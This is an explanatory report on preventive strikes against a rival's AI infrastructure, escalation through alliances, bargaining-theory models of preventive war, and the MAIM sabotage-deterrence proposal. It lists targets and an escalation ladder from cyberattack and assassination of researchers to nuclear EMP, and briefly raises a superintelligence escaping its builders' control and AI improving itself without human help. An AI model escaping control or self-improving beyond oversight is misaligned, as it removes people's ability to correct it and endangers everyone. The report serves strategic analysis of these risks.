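# Military Strikes on a Rival's AI and Technological Capacity, and How Alliances Could Widen Them into General War

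## What a preventive strike is and why AI has become a possible target

A preventive strike is an attack that a state makes on a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming stronger later. States have struck fleets and nuclear reactors for this reason. In the past few years, strategists have begun to ask whether a government that feared a rival's progress in artificial intelligence would bomb the data centres and chip factories behind it, or sabotage them covertly. They mostly have in mind the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised to defend dozens of allies, so an attack on a single data centre might lead to a wider war.

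### Kinds of strike, and the steps below them

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is a standard example of a preventive attack. The United States had imposed an oil embargo and begun a large shipbuilding programme, so Japan's chances in a war would get worse with every month it waited, even though the United States was not about to attack.

A state launches a preemptive strike when it believes a rival is about to attack, a more immediate danger than the one behind a preventive strike. The textbook example is from 5 June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed near its border. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, so even this example is not clear-cut.

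A counterproliferation strike is a preventive strike on the facilities a state is using to build a weapon its rivals fear. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that Israel's government believed would give Saddam Hussein a nuclear bomb. An attack on a rival's AI data centres would most closely resemble this kind of strike, except that the buildings usually serve commercial customers too.

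The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not. He defines "preventive attack" broadly to include cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of bombing. This broad definition is useful here because a government that wants to slow a rival's AI could try many other measures before launching missiles.

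Espionage is the mildest measure. A spy who copies a rival's AI system damages nothing, so most people would not call it an attack, though it can help prepare one. Covert sabotage causes damage that the victim can mistake for bad luck, such as a failed transformer or corrupted training data. A cyberattack can do similar damage from a distance, by wiping servers or shutting down their cooling, and the victim may know that someone did it without knowing who. Kinetic attack, the most severe, is physical destruction with missiles, bombs or drones. Some measures on Mueller's list, such as assassinating researchers or frightening off investors, do not fit neatly on this scale.

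More damaging attacks tend to be harder to hide. Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a saboteur who expects never to be caught, but an act small enough to deny will often do less harm. A government that wanted to set its rival back by years rather than weeks would therefore probably need an attack it could not hide.

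### What there is to hit

Training a leading AI model means running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. People in the field call these chips, and the data centres that house and power them, "compute".

The chips come from a long supply chain with few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the non-profit 80,000 Hours. China also cannot make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about fifty times China's, but this production is vulnerable because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips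 that American firms design.

Data centres are the most obvious targets. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States held around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%. It estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. OpenAI was faster at Abilene, Texas, where the first phase of its Stargate site drew power after thirteen months. By December 2025 the site was running an estimated 100,000 advanced chips. These are peacetime figures, but they give a rough idea of how long it might take to replace a data centre.

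Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity does not become useful compute without advanced chips and memory. Electricity is the input to AI that outsiders most often overrate, and they sometimes conclude that China will win the AI race because it generates about twice as much power as the United States. Chips are also useless without power, which makes substations and transmission lines possible targets for an attacker.

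AI capacity also includes researchers, who can move. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to figures Qian cites.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the only item in this inventory that isn't physical. They are stored on physical drives, but anyone who has them can copy them like any other file, and most Chinese AI companies publicly release the weights of their best models. A missile that destroys one copy would therefore not eliminate a model already stored in many places.

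Chinese companies rent much of their compute abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of top American chips in Norway. In 2025, 80,000 Hours reports, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. An attacker who wanted to destroy China's AI compute would therefore find some of it in countries outside the conflict, including Norway, a NATO member.

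### Why anyone would consider it

The motive for a preventive strike on AI comes more from what people expect AI to do than from what it can do now. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that matches human researchers could help build its own successor.

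Some strategists conclude from this that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could secure its aims against all rivals and keep doing so. Mueller lists the powers that believers in AGI have claimed for it, including military and cyber weapons that no other state could resist, defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who expected a rival to gain these powers first might believe the state's survival was at stake.

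Scholars disagree about whether any such advantage is possible. James Fearon, another political scientist, argues in the same collection that AGI would not free anyone from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, a first strike would have to succeed against its missiles, submarines and bombers all at once, and the attacker could never test the plan against those actual forces. The defender could add decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from networks. Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder, since a state facing one could smuggle its bombs in or release them from undersea drones. If he is right, a country with AGI and an enormous economic lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival and would have only limited power to bully one.

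This argument is strong for states with well-hidden nuclear forces but less reassuring for other states. Fearon concedes that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less than national survival, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

Leaders could order a strike even if Fearon is right, because their decision depends on what they believe. Mueller holds that beliefs about how close AGI is, and what it will bring, matter more for stability than the facts do. A government could therefore go to war over an advantage that was never going to exist. Mueller adds that even a state that already had AGI might strike, to keep others from getting it.

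### What allies promise, and how a conflict grows

An alliance is a promise between states, usually in a treaty, to help if someone attacks one of them. The treaty describes the event that obliges an ally to act, which lawyers call the *casus foederis*. Treaties differ in how much help an ally owes and whether it must send troops. When a strong state promises to fight for a weaker one, it hopes that the promise alone will keep attackers away, which is called extended deterrence. The strong state may fail to help when its help is due (abandonment), or the promise may draw it into a war that it would otherwise have stayed out of (entrapment).

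Suppose one power sabotages a rival's data centre and the rival answers with missiles. The conflict has become more violent, which is vertical escalation. If the rival launched the missiles from a base in a third country, and that country then comes under fire, the conflict has also spread to another state, which is horizontal escalation.

AI adds a particular reason to fear vertical escalation. A state whose data centres are attacked would naturally respond by attacking the other side's, but Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might be happy with that exchange, because its rival would lose more. To deter such a state, the rival would have to threaten something worse than an attack on its data centres.

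### Where things stand in late 2026

American companies lead in AI, but published estimates of their lead range from almost nothing to most of a year.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

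By contrast, Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index report as concluding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. On a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On a programming test CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. When the best models have nearly mastered a test, scores bunch near the top, and a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of progress. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen.

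A similar exercise that included the British AI Security Institute had a similar result, so the finding does not rest only on CAISI, which is an arm of one of the competitors. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the new Chinese model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September (Associated Press, *As the World Debates the Risks of AI*, 2026).

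The American lead therefore seems to be six to nine months, and it may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that the gap could reach nine months. The causes he cited included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The true lead may also be larger than public releases suggest, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds two months to the lead for this reason.

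This gap is short compared with the two years it takes to build an American data centre, so a strike that destroyed enough hardware could, in theory, close it. But China's position depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, through distillation and other means. The evidence for that number is thin, but if it is even roughly right, a Chinese attack that halted American AI would also slow Chinese AI. Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would rather let the Americans develop the technology first and then make better use of it themselves.

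Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States relax, and nobody had a clear answer.

Analysts now openly discuss using force. Mueller lists data centres, chip foundries and power lines among the possible targets, and long-range missiles among the means. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, advised American policymakers to rehearse when and how they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. No state is yet known to have attacked another to stop its AI development. An Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre during the war of 2026, but that war was not about AI. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because the victim may mistake it for an equipment failure.

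With no case to study, anyone judging the odds has to reason from related evidence. Game theorists have worked out when a state in decline would prefer war now to a worse bargain later. Historians have a record of attacks on nuclear programmes, including the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, and a much longer record of allies who joined wars or stayed out of them. The war of 2026 also brought the first wartime strikes on commercial data centres. Lawyers can examine how treaties would apply to a hypothetical attack, and researchers have presented invented crises to survey respondents and to players in exercises. All of this evidence differs in some way from a real strike on AI. AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied onto a hard drive, and players in an exercise know that the missiles are not real.

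## What bargaining theory says about striking a rising rival

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so the two governments would have done better to agree at the start on whatever terms end the war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that understand this still go to war, and much of the later formal work on preventive war builds on his answer.

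He imagines two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The same reasoning applies when the odds are uneven. If a state would win with probability p, both sides prefer peace at any division that gives it a share between p minus its own cost of war and p plus its rival's cost.

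Given this result, several familiar explanations of war fail. A state may expect to gain from attacking, but its rival can then gain by offering it enough not to attack. A state may also see that its rival is growing stronger, but the rival has good reason to offer concessions while it is still weak. Fearon thinks two explanations still hold.

One reason bargaining can fail is that states keep secrets and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's forces. Japan's government would have accepted a compromise, but it couldn't correct the mistake. Russia would not have believed its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. AI could make this problem worse. If a government broke into a rival's network to prove how good its AI was, it would also show the rival which vulnerability to fix.

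The other explanation, which covers preventive war, is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

A prize that cannot be shared is not enough to explain war, though people who talk about an AI race often suggest this explanation because only one state can get there first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that both states would prefer to draw lots for the prize, at the same odds as war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't, because the loser of the draw could refuse to honour it and fight anyway, so this explanation also depends on a commitment problem.

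### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, say the years before and after one of them builds a powerful AI. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 later.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

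If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival is strong and sets the terms, so it will offer just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, less than war is worth, so the declining state fights.

The rival can expect only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. Both states would do better under a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 over the two periods and the rival 0.6. But this deal would require the rival to hand over 0.4 in the second period, when nothing could make it hand over more than 0.1.

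A smaller decline need not lead to war. If the declining state would still win with probability 0.5 later, peace can give it 1 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 it expects from war. The two are equal when its later chance of winning is 0.4.

These figures assume that the rising state dictates the later terms, as in Fearon's model. Powell instead considers the most that the rising state could credibly promise. It would never accept less than it could get by fighting, which in the second period is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it could promise at most 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war, and any steeper decline would make war worth more. Powell shows more generally that bargaining must fail when the rising state's expected payoff from fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In this example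 both amounts are 0.2.

Neither state has misjudged the other here, and neither is especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. In his example from 1990, if Saddam Hussein had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, he would have had great leverage over the price of oil, but he would not have invaded the United States next. Similarly, a government might fear a rival's AGI because it expected to give way on trade, technology or Taiwan for decades afterwards, even if it did not expect an attack.

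German leaders reasoned along these lines in 1914. They feared the growth of Russian military power, particularly because it could let Russia press its claims in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

### How much destruction a preventive war can bear

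In Fearon's full model the bargaining goes on forever. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero. A state that cares a lot about the future will accept a one-time loss to avoid even a fairly small permanent one. This is worrying for AI because the people who expect it to give a state a decisive strategic advantage also expect that advantage to last.

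But a major war may permanently destroy much of what the states are competing for. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of this prize. If the states are patient and face a single lasting shift in power, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift in power would justify attacking.

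Nuclear war would presumably pass that mark. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The outcome then depends at least as heavily on how much each side cares about the issue as on its conventional strength, so a probability of victory such as 0.7 means much less than it did in 1914.

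### A limited strike

A government that feared a rival's AI would have less costly options than general war. Suppose it can attack only the AI programme, at cost k, and the attack works with probability s. If the attack works, the government's chance of winning a later war stays at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.2, which raises what it can demand in the second period from 0.1 to 0.6. The strike is therefore better than doing nothing only if 0.5s is greater than k.

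With an 80% chance of success, the strike has an expected benefit of 0.4 against a cost of 0.1, so it looks worthwhile. It is even better than general war, because it raises the value of peace from 1.1 to 1.4. But this assumes that the rival keeps making the same concessions after being bombed. If it stops, the lost concessions should be counted in k.

The risk of escalation also belongs in k, and it soon dominates the calculation. Suppose the losses from a nuclear exchange would be ten times what the prize is worth in one period. A 3% chance that the strike led to one would add 0.3 to k and wipe out the gain. The case for a limited strike therefore depends heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

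The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. In the model, a strike either succeeds or fails, but the owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it. If the rival recovered halfway through the second period, the gain would be roughly 0.25s. If it had kept copies of its model weights beyond the attacker's reach, s might be close to zero.

### Striking a programme that may not exist

In the models discussed so far, the declining state knows exactly what its rival is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop that assumption. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. These investments take time to increase the rising state's power, and the declining state can attack before they do.

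If everyone can see the investment, there is peace, because a government that knows its programme will be bombed before it is finished has no reason to start it. (MAIM, the claim that rivals can deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, requires much the same visibility.) If the investment can be hidden, a government may be tempted to finish it in secret, before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

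The limited strike can be worthwhile for the attacker even when the evidence is weak. Let b be the probability the attacker assigns to the dangerous programme existing. The strike is now worthwhile if 0.5 × s × b is greater than k. With s at 0.8 and k at 0.1, any b above 25% is enough. An attacker that followed this rule could be wrong nearly three times out of four and still think it had chosen well each time. If the strike's cost, k, were 0.2, the attacker would have to be more than 50% sure. Effective weapons that cost the attacker little therefore lower the standard of proof, which is worrying in the case of deniable cyberattacks.

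Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, applied the theory to the American invasion of 2003. The invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they had gone to war over and no active nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein could have let inspectors search freely, but he had a reason not to, because they would also have recorded where his ordinary weapons were, and his enemies could have used that information. A government that opened its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors would face the same problem, since an inspector who could confirm that a training run was harmless might also learn how to copy it.

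The best time to strike can come before the evidence is good, because the rival may protect its programme while the government waits. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that may be working towards a nuclear weapon while another state observes its efforts and progress imperfectly over time. Using the numbers above, suppose a government is 30% sure today and has an 80% chance of destroying the programme if it strikes. The strike is worth 0.12, slightly more than the 0.1 the government would lose by carrying it out. In a year the government might be 60% sure, but if the rival had by then moved the programme underground and cut the chance of success to 30%, the strike would be worth only 0.09, less than the government would lose.

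American and Chinese companies advertise their AI programmes, so the doubt is whether a given programme is about to produce something that changes the balance of power, not whether it exists. The equivalent of Iraq's missing weapons would be a superintelligence that was never going to work, or one that worked but gave no military advantage. If Fearon is right that AGI cannot cancel nuclear deterrence, b is low for the outcome that would matter most, and a strike to prevent that outcome is a mistake even if it succeeds.

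Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case is also less reassuring because AI progress comes largely from companies that build data centres to make money. That makes it look more like the economic growth they set aside than like a military project such as a secret weapon, which a threat can deter a government from ordering. A threat might still persuade a government to restrain its companies, but the government would have to give up a large part of its economic growth to comply.

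### Why a leader might strike before a laggard

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. They examine variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and three scenarios in which that pressure could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

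The two-period example suggests why a state that is ahead could have more reason to attack than one about to be left behind, even though the second seems to have more to fear. Suppose a state that alone has AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 after its rival catches up. War now gives it 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and peace at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so it attacks. Now suppose a state is level with its rival but expects the rival to get AGI first, so that its chances will also fall by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. War gives this state only 0.9, while peace can give it 1.0, because it is too weak now to gain enough from fighting.

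Some of this contrast comes from the model having only two periods. If states bargain forever and care a great deal about the future, the decision to fight depends almost entirely on the size of the drop in power, and the state that started level might fight too. But the contrast returns if the model lets the damage a state suffers in war depend on its opponent. A weak enemy does less damage than a strong one, so a dominant state should be readier to attack over a given loss of power than a state facing an equal.

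If Burdette and Demelash are right, the discussion in Washington of what a desperate China might do to American data centres covers only part of the danger. American companies are ahead, so the United States is the state most likely to gain a temporary monopoly. Its leaders would then have to decide whether to let China catch up.

The strength of the finding is uncertain because it is a judgement based on scenarios rather than a frequency counted from cases, and it puts no number on "low in absolute terms". It also depends on what leaders believe. When the newsletter Import AI covered the paper under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, its answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It added that when people who work on AI policy brief governments thoroughly on what AI may soon do, they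 could help produce the fear that leads to an attack.

### How well AI fits the model

In the model, power shifts in a single step, both sides foresee the shift, and it is permanent. A shift caused by AI is likely to differ in all three respects.

A gradual shift in power gives the declining state less reason to fight. Suppose there are three periods rather than two, and its chances of winning a war fall from 0.7 straight to 0.2 and stay there. War at the outset gives it 2.0, and peace gives it at most 1.3. If its chances pass through 0.45 on the way down, peace can give it 1.8. It would still fight, but it loses much less by waiting because it keeps some bargaining power for longer. The incentive to fight therefore depends on how far power can move before the two states can revise their bargain. Diplomats often need years to settle a treaty, while the best AI models improve noticeably within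 months, so even a change that engineers consider gradual might seem sudden to a foreign ministry.

Military power would probably change more slowly than AI models do. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working one takes factories, production processes and training exercises. He also guesses that better targeting would help defenders more than attackers, because an army taking territory has to cross open ground. These delays make peace easier to keep, but they also give a rival more time to see the threat coming and respond.

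Bargaining theory can support either side of the question of whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a quick and open race might therefore be more stable. This fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden progress leads to mistaken attacks. But in Powell's model, the rapid shift in power itself causes bargaining to break down.

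Powell's worry seems more serious, because better information does not always calm people down. He uses the approach to the Second World War as an example. In the 1930s British ministers were unsure what Hitler wanted and made one concession after another in the hope of satisfying him. War came when they were fairly certain that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. Likewise, a government might be more inclined to strike if it knew its rival was a year from a decisive advantage than if it were only guessing.

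Leads in AI can also be temporary. A laggard that expects to catch up has less reason to gamble on a war, provided the leader leaves it alone in the meantime. But the leader then expects to decline, like the declining state in the worked example. A temporary lead therefore shifts some of the motive for attack from the laggard to the leader, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding.

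States often bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, so a state that makes a concession is weaker afterward. Advanced chips are similar, since a government that lets a rival buy them helps it build AI that the government may later have to bargain against. Powell reports that in another of Fearon's models, states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. They fight when a small concession can cause a sudden jump in power, as when the next strip of land includes a mountain pass.

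Much depends on whether a small increase in computing power could produce a sudden, large gain in military power. If military power rises smoothly with the number of chips, the two sides can keep bargaining over export controls indefinitely. But if AI can improve itself without human help once it has enough compute, the last shipment before that threshold is very dangerous to sell, and neither side knows where the threshold is.

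Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by transferring some of its new strength to its rival. In earlier centuries, European powers did this with land and called it "compensation". Chips and model weights are easier to hand over than provinces, but promises of restraint would still have to be enforced somehow.

### From a mechanism to a forecast

The theory is useful for exposing bad arguments. "Our rival is getting stronger, so we must strike now" doesn't explain why the rival can't offer a deal that would prevent war, and anyone who makes the argument about AI should be able to say which promise would fail and why. Analysts can also use the theory to work out what they need to know, though it doesn't provide the answers: how fast power will shift, how long the shift will last, how likely a strike is to work and what losses it would bring. Every number in the examples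 above is invented, and small changes to them can change the predicted outcome from war to peace.

Even the right numbers would not be enough to predict whether a war will break out. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Rivals can face a commitment problem for decades without fighting. Fearon is similarly cautious about his best example, Germany in July 1914. German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, though it made them much more willing to risk one.

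These models also treat each state as a single, calm, calculating decision-maker, which governments are not. If leaders behaved this way, a rival's stubbornness in a crisis should sometimes persuade them that the rival was militarily stronger than they had thought, and diplomatic archives should contain memos recording this. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear instance.

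## The argument that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage

In the peaceful case of Debs and Monteiro's model, a government never starts a weapons programme because it knows that a rival would bomb the programme before it was finished. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that a similar threat could hold back the race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) of the nuclear age.

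The paper predicts that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A threatened state would sabotage the rival's project, or threaten to, and AI projects are fragile enough to make the threat serious. The paper advises governments to accept this and make the standoff as stable as they can. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Delaney says that several responses to the paper confused the prediction with the advice. Someone could believe that China would attack an American superintelligence project and still think it reckless to encourage the idea.

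The prediction also comes in a stronger and a weaker form. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the paper, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), says that states "would likely threaten" to do so. The difference matters because a state whose threat works never has to carry it out, so if sabotage happens, deterrence has failed, at least for the moment.

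### From cyberattack to nuclear weapons

Delaney lists what China might do to an American AI project, from least to most severe. It could start with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then move to sabotage that nobody claims, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Next, it could frequently assassinate leading researchers, and then fire conventional missiles at data centres and the power grid. Finally, it could use small nuclear warheads against AI infrastructure, or detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

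Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss such a ladder with their rivals in advance, so that each side knows roughly which actions would provoke which responses. They also want states to open their AI projects to some inspection, and to avoid fortifying them in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence under MAD, in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack and so needs weapons that will survive it. Under MAIM, a state wrecks its rival's project before the project can produce anything dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They call this approach preemption, but most of the measures on the ladder would be preventive.

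In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made MAD reliable, such as near-certain retaliation and a clear culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM differs from MAD in needing neither, because sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not anyone knows who did it.

Sabotage under MAIM can damage a rival's project without being attributed to anyone, but their advice also requires it to send a message. They say that if talks fail, early and limited attacks can tell the rival that it has crossed a line. An operator who blames a failed transformer on the manufacturer has not received that message. To send it, the saboteur would have to admit what it did, at least privately, which gives the victim someone to retaliate against.

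### Would China expect to lose everything?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this expectation will lead China to attack American AI development. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. He gives them credences of about 70%, 60% and 60%. He casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, and notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

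In his view, the loss China expects must be as severe as the Communist Party falling from power or China ceasing to be a great power. MAIM's supporters think such a loss could follow from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A small lead might then quickly become enormous. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could let one country leap ahead. They worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that can invent and field new weapons much faster than its rivals can respond.

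Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence that recursion would work this way is mostly that the heads of AI companies are planning for it. These executives need to raise money, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But Hendrycks and Khoja make the narrower point that a government cannot stake its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

An American superintelligence could also escape American control, which would endanger China and everyone else, whatever Washington intended. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the allies of a state attempting recursion would be gravely concerned. The United States might therefore have to ask allies to help defend a project that frightened them too.

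Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that China would expect such a complete defeat. Delaney accepts much of Fearon's argument that AGI could not safely disarm a nuclear power. He imagines swarms of tiny drones setting off small explosions to block missile launchers, but concludes that dozens of warheads would probably still be usable. LawAI, a commentary on AI and nuclear deterrence, points out that nuclear weapons are primitive machines by today's standards and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. Cyberattacks have also done less damage than people once feared. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable Ukrainian society. It adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into a system physically disconnected from outside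 networks.

This is a strong argument against expecting conquest, but it depends on what Chinese leaders would believe. Delaney thinks China's spies would follow American progress closely, and that a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to react. A much faster takeoff might surprise China, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. CNAS similarly found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley.

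Chinese officials worry in public about American military dominance. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, opposing the use of a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance". He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, so his remark is weak evidence of Chinese concern about superintelligence.

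Delaney's 70% seems high, since it requires Chinese leaders both to believe in superintelligence and to doubt that their nuclear weapons would protect them. But China might attack even if its leaders held neither belief. In Fearon's account of preventive war, fear of decades of worse bargains is enough for a declining state to attack. If Chinese leaders reasoned that way, Delaney's estimate would leave out some of the reasons China might attack.

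### Would China attack?

Delaney counts this premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. That is roughly the low end of current estimates of the American lead, so a delay of that size could matter a great deal.

The commitment problem would give China its motive, since the United States could not bind itself to respect China's sovereignty once nobody could force it to. Delaney considers an unusual solution, in which the United States builds its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create an AI without the same rule. He suspects Washington would not want to constrain itself so tightly. A dominant United States might also leave China alone because crushing it would not be worth the losses, but Chinese leaders would have to rely on that American judgment, which could change.

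Critics have objected that China would have no clear point at which to act. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but the United States could expand an AI project gradually, adding chips and lengthening training runs, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a red line, arguing that a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation by themselves would clearly justify disruption. They concede that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they think deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which is more careful with its aircraft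 because it does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down.

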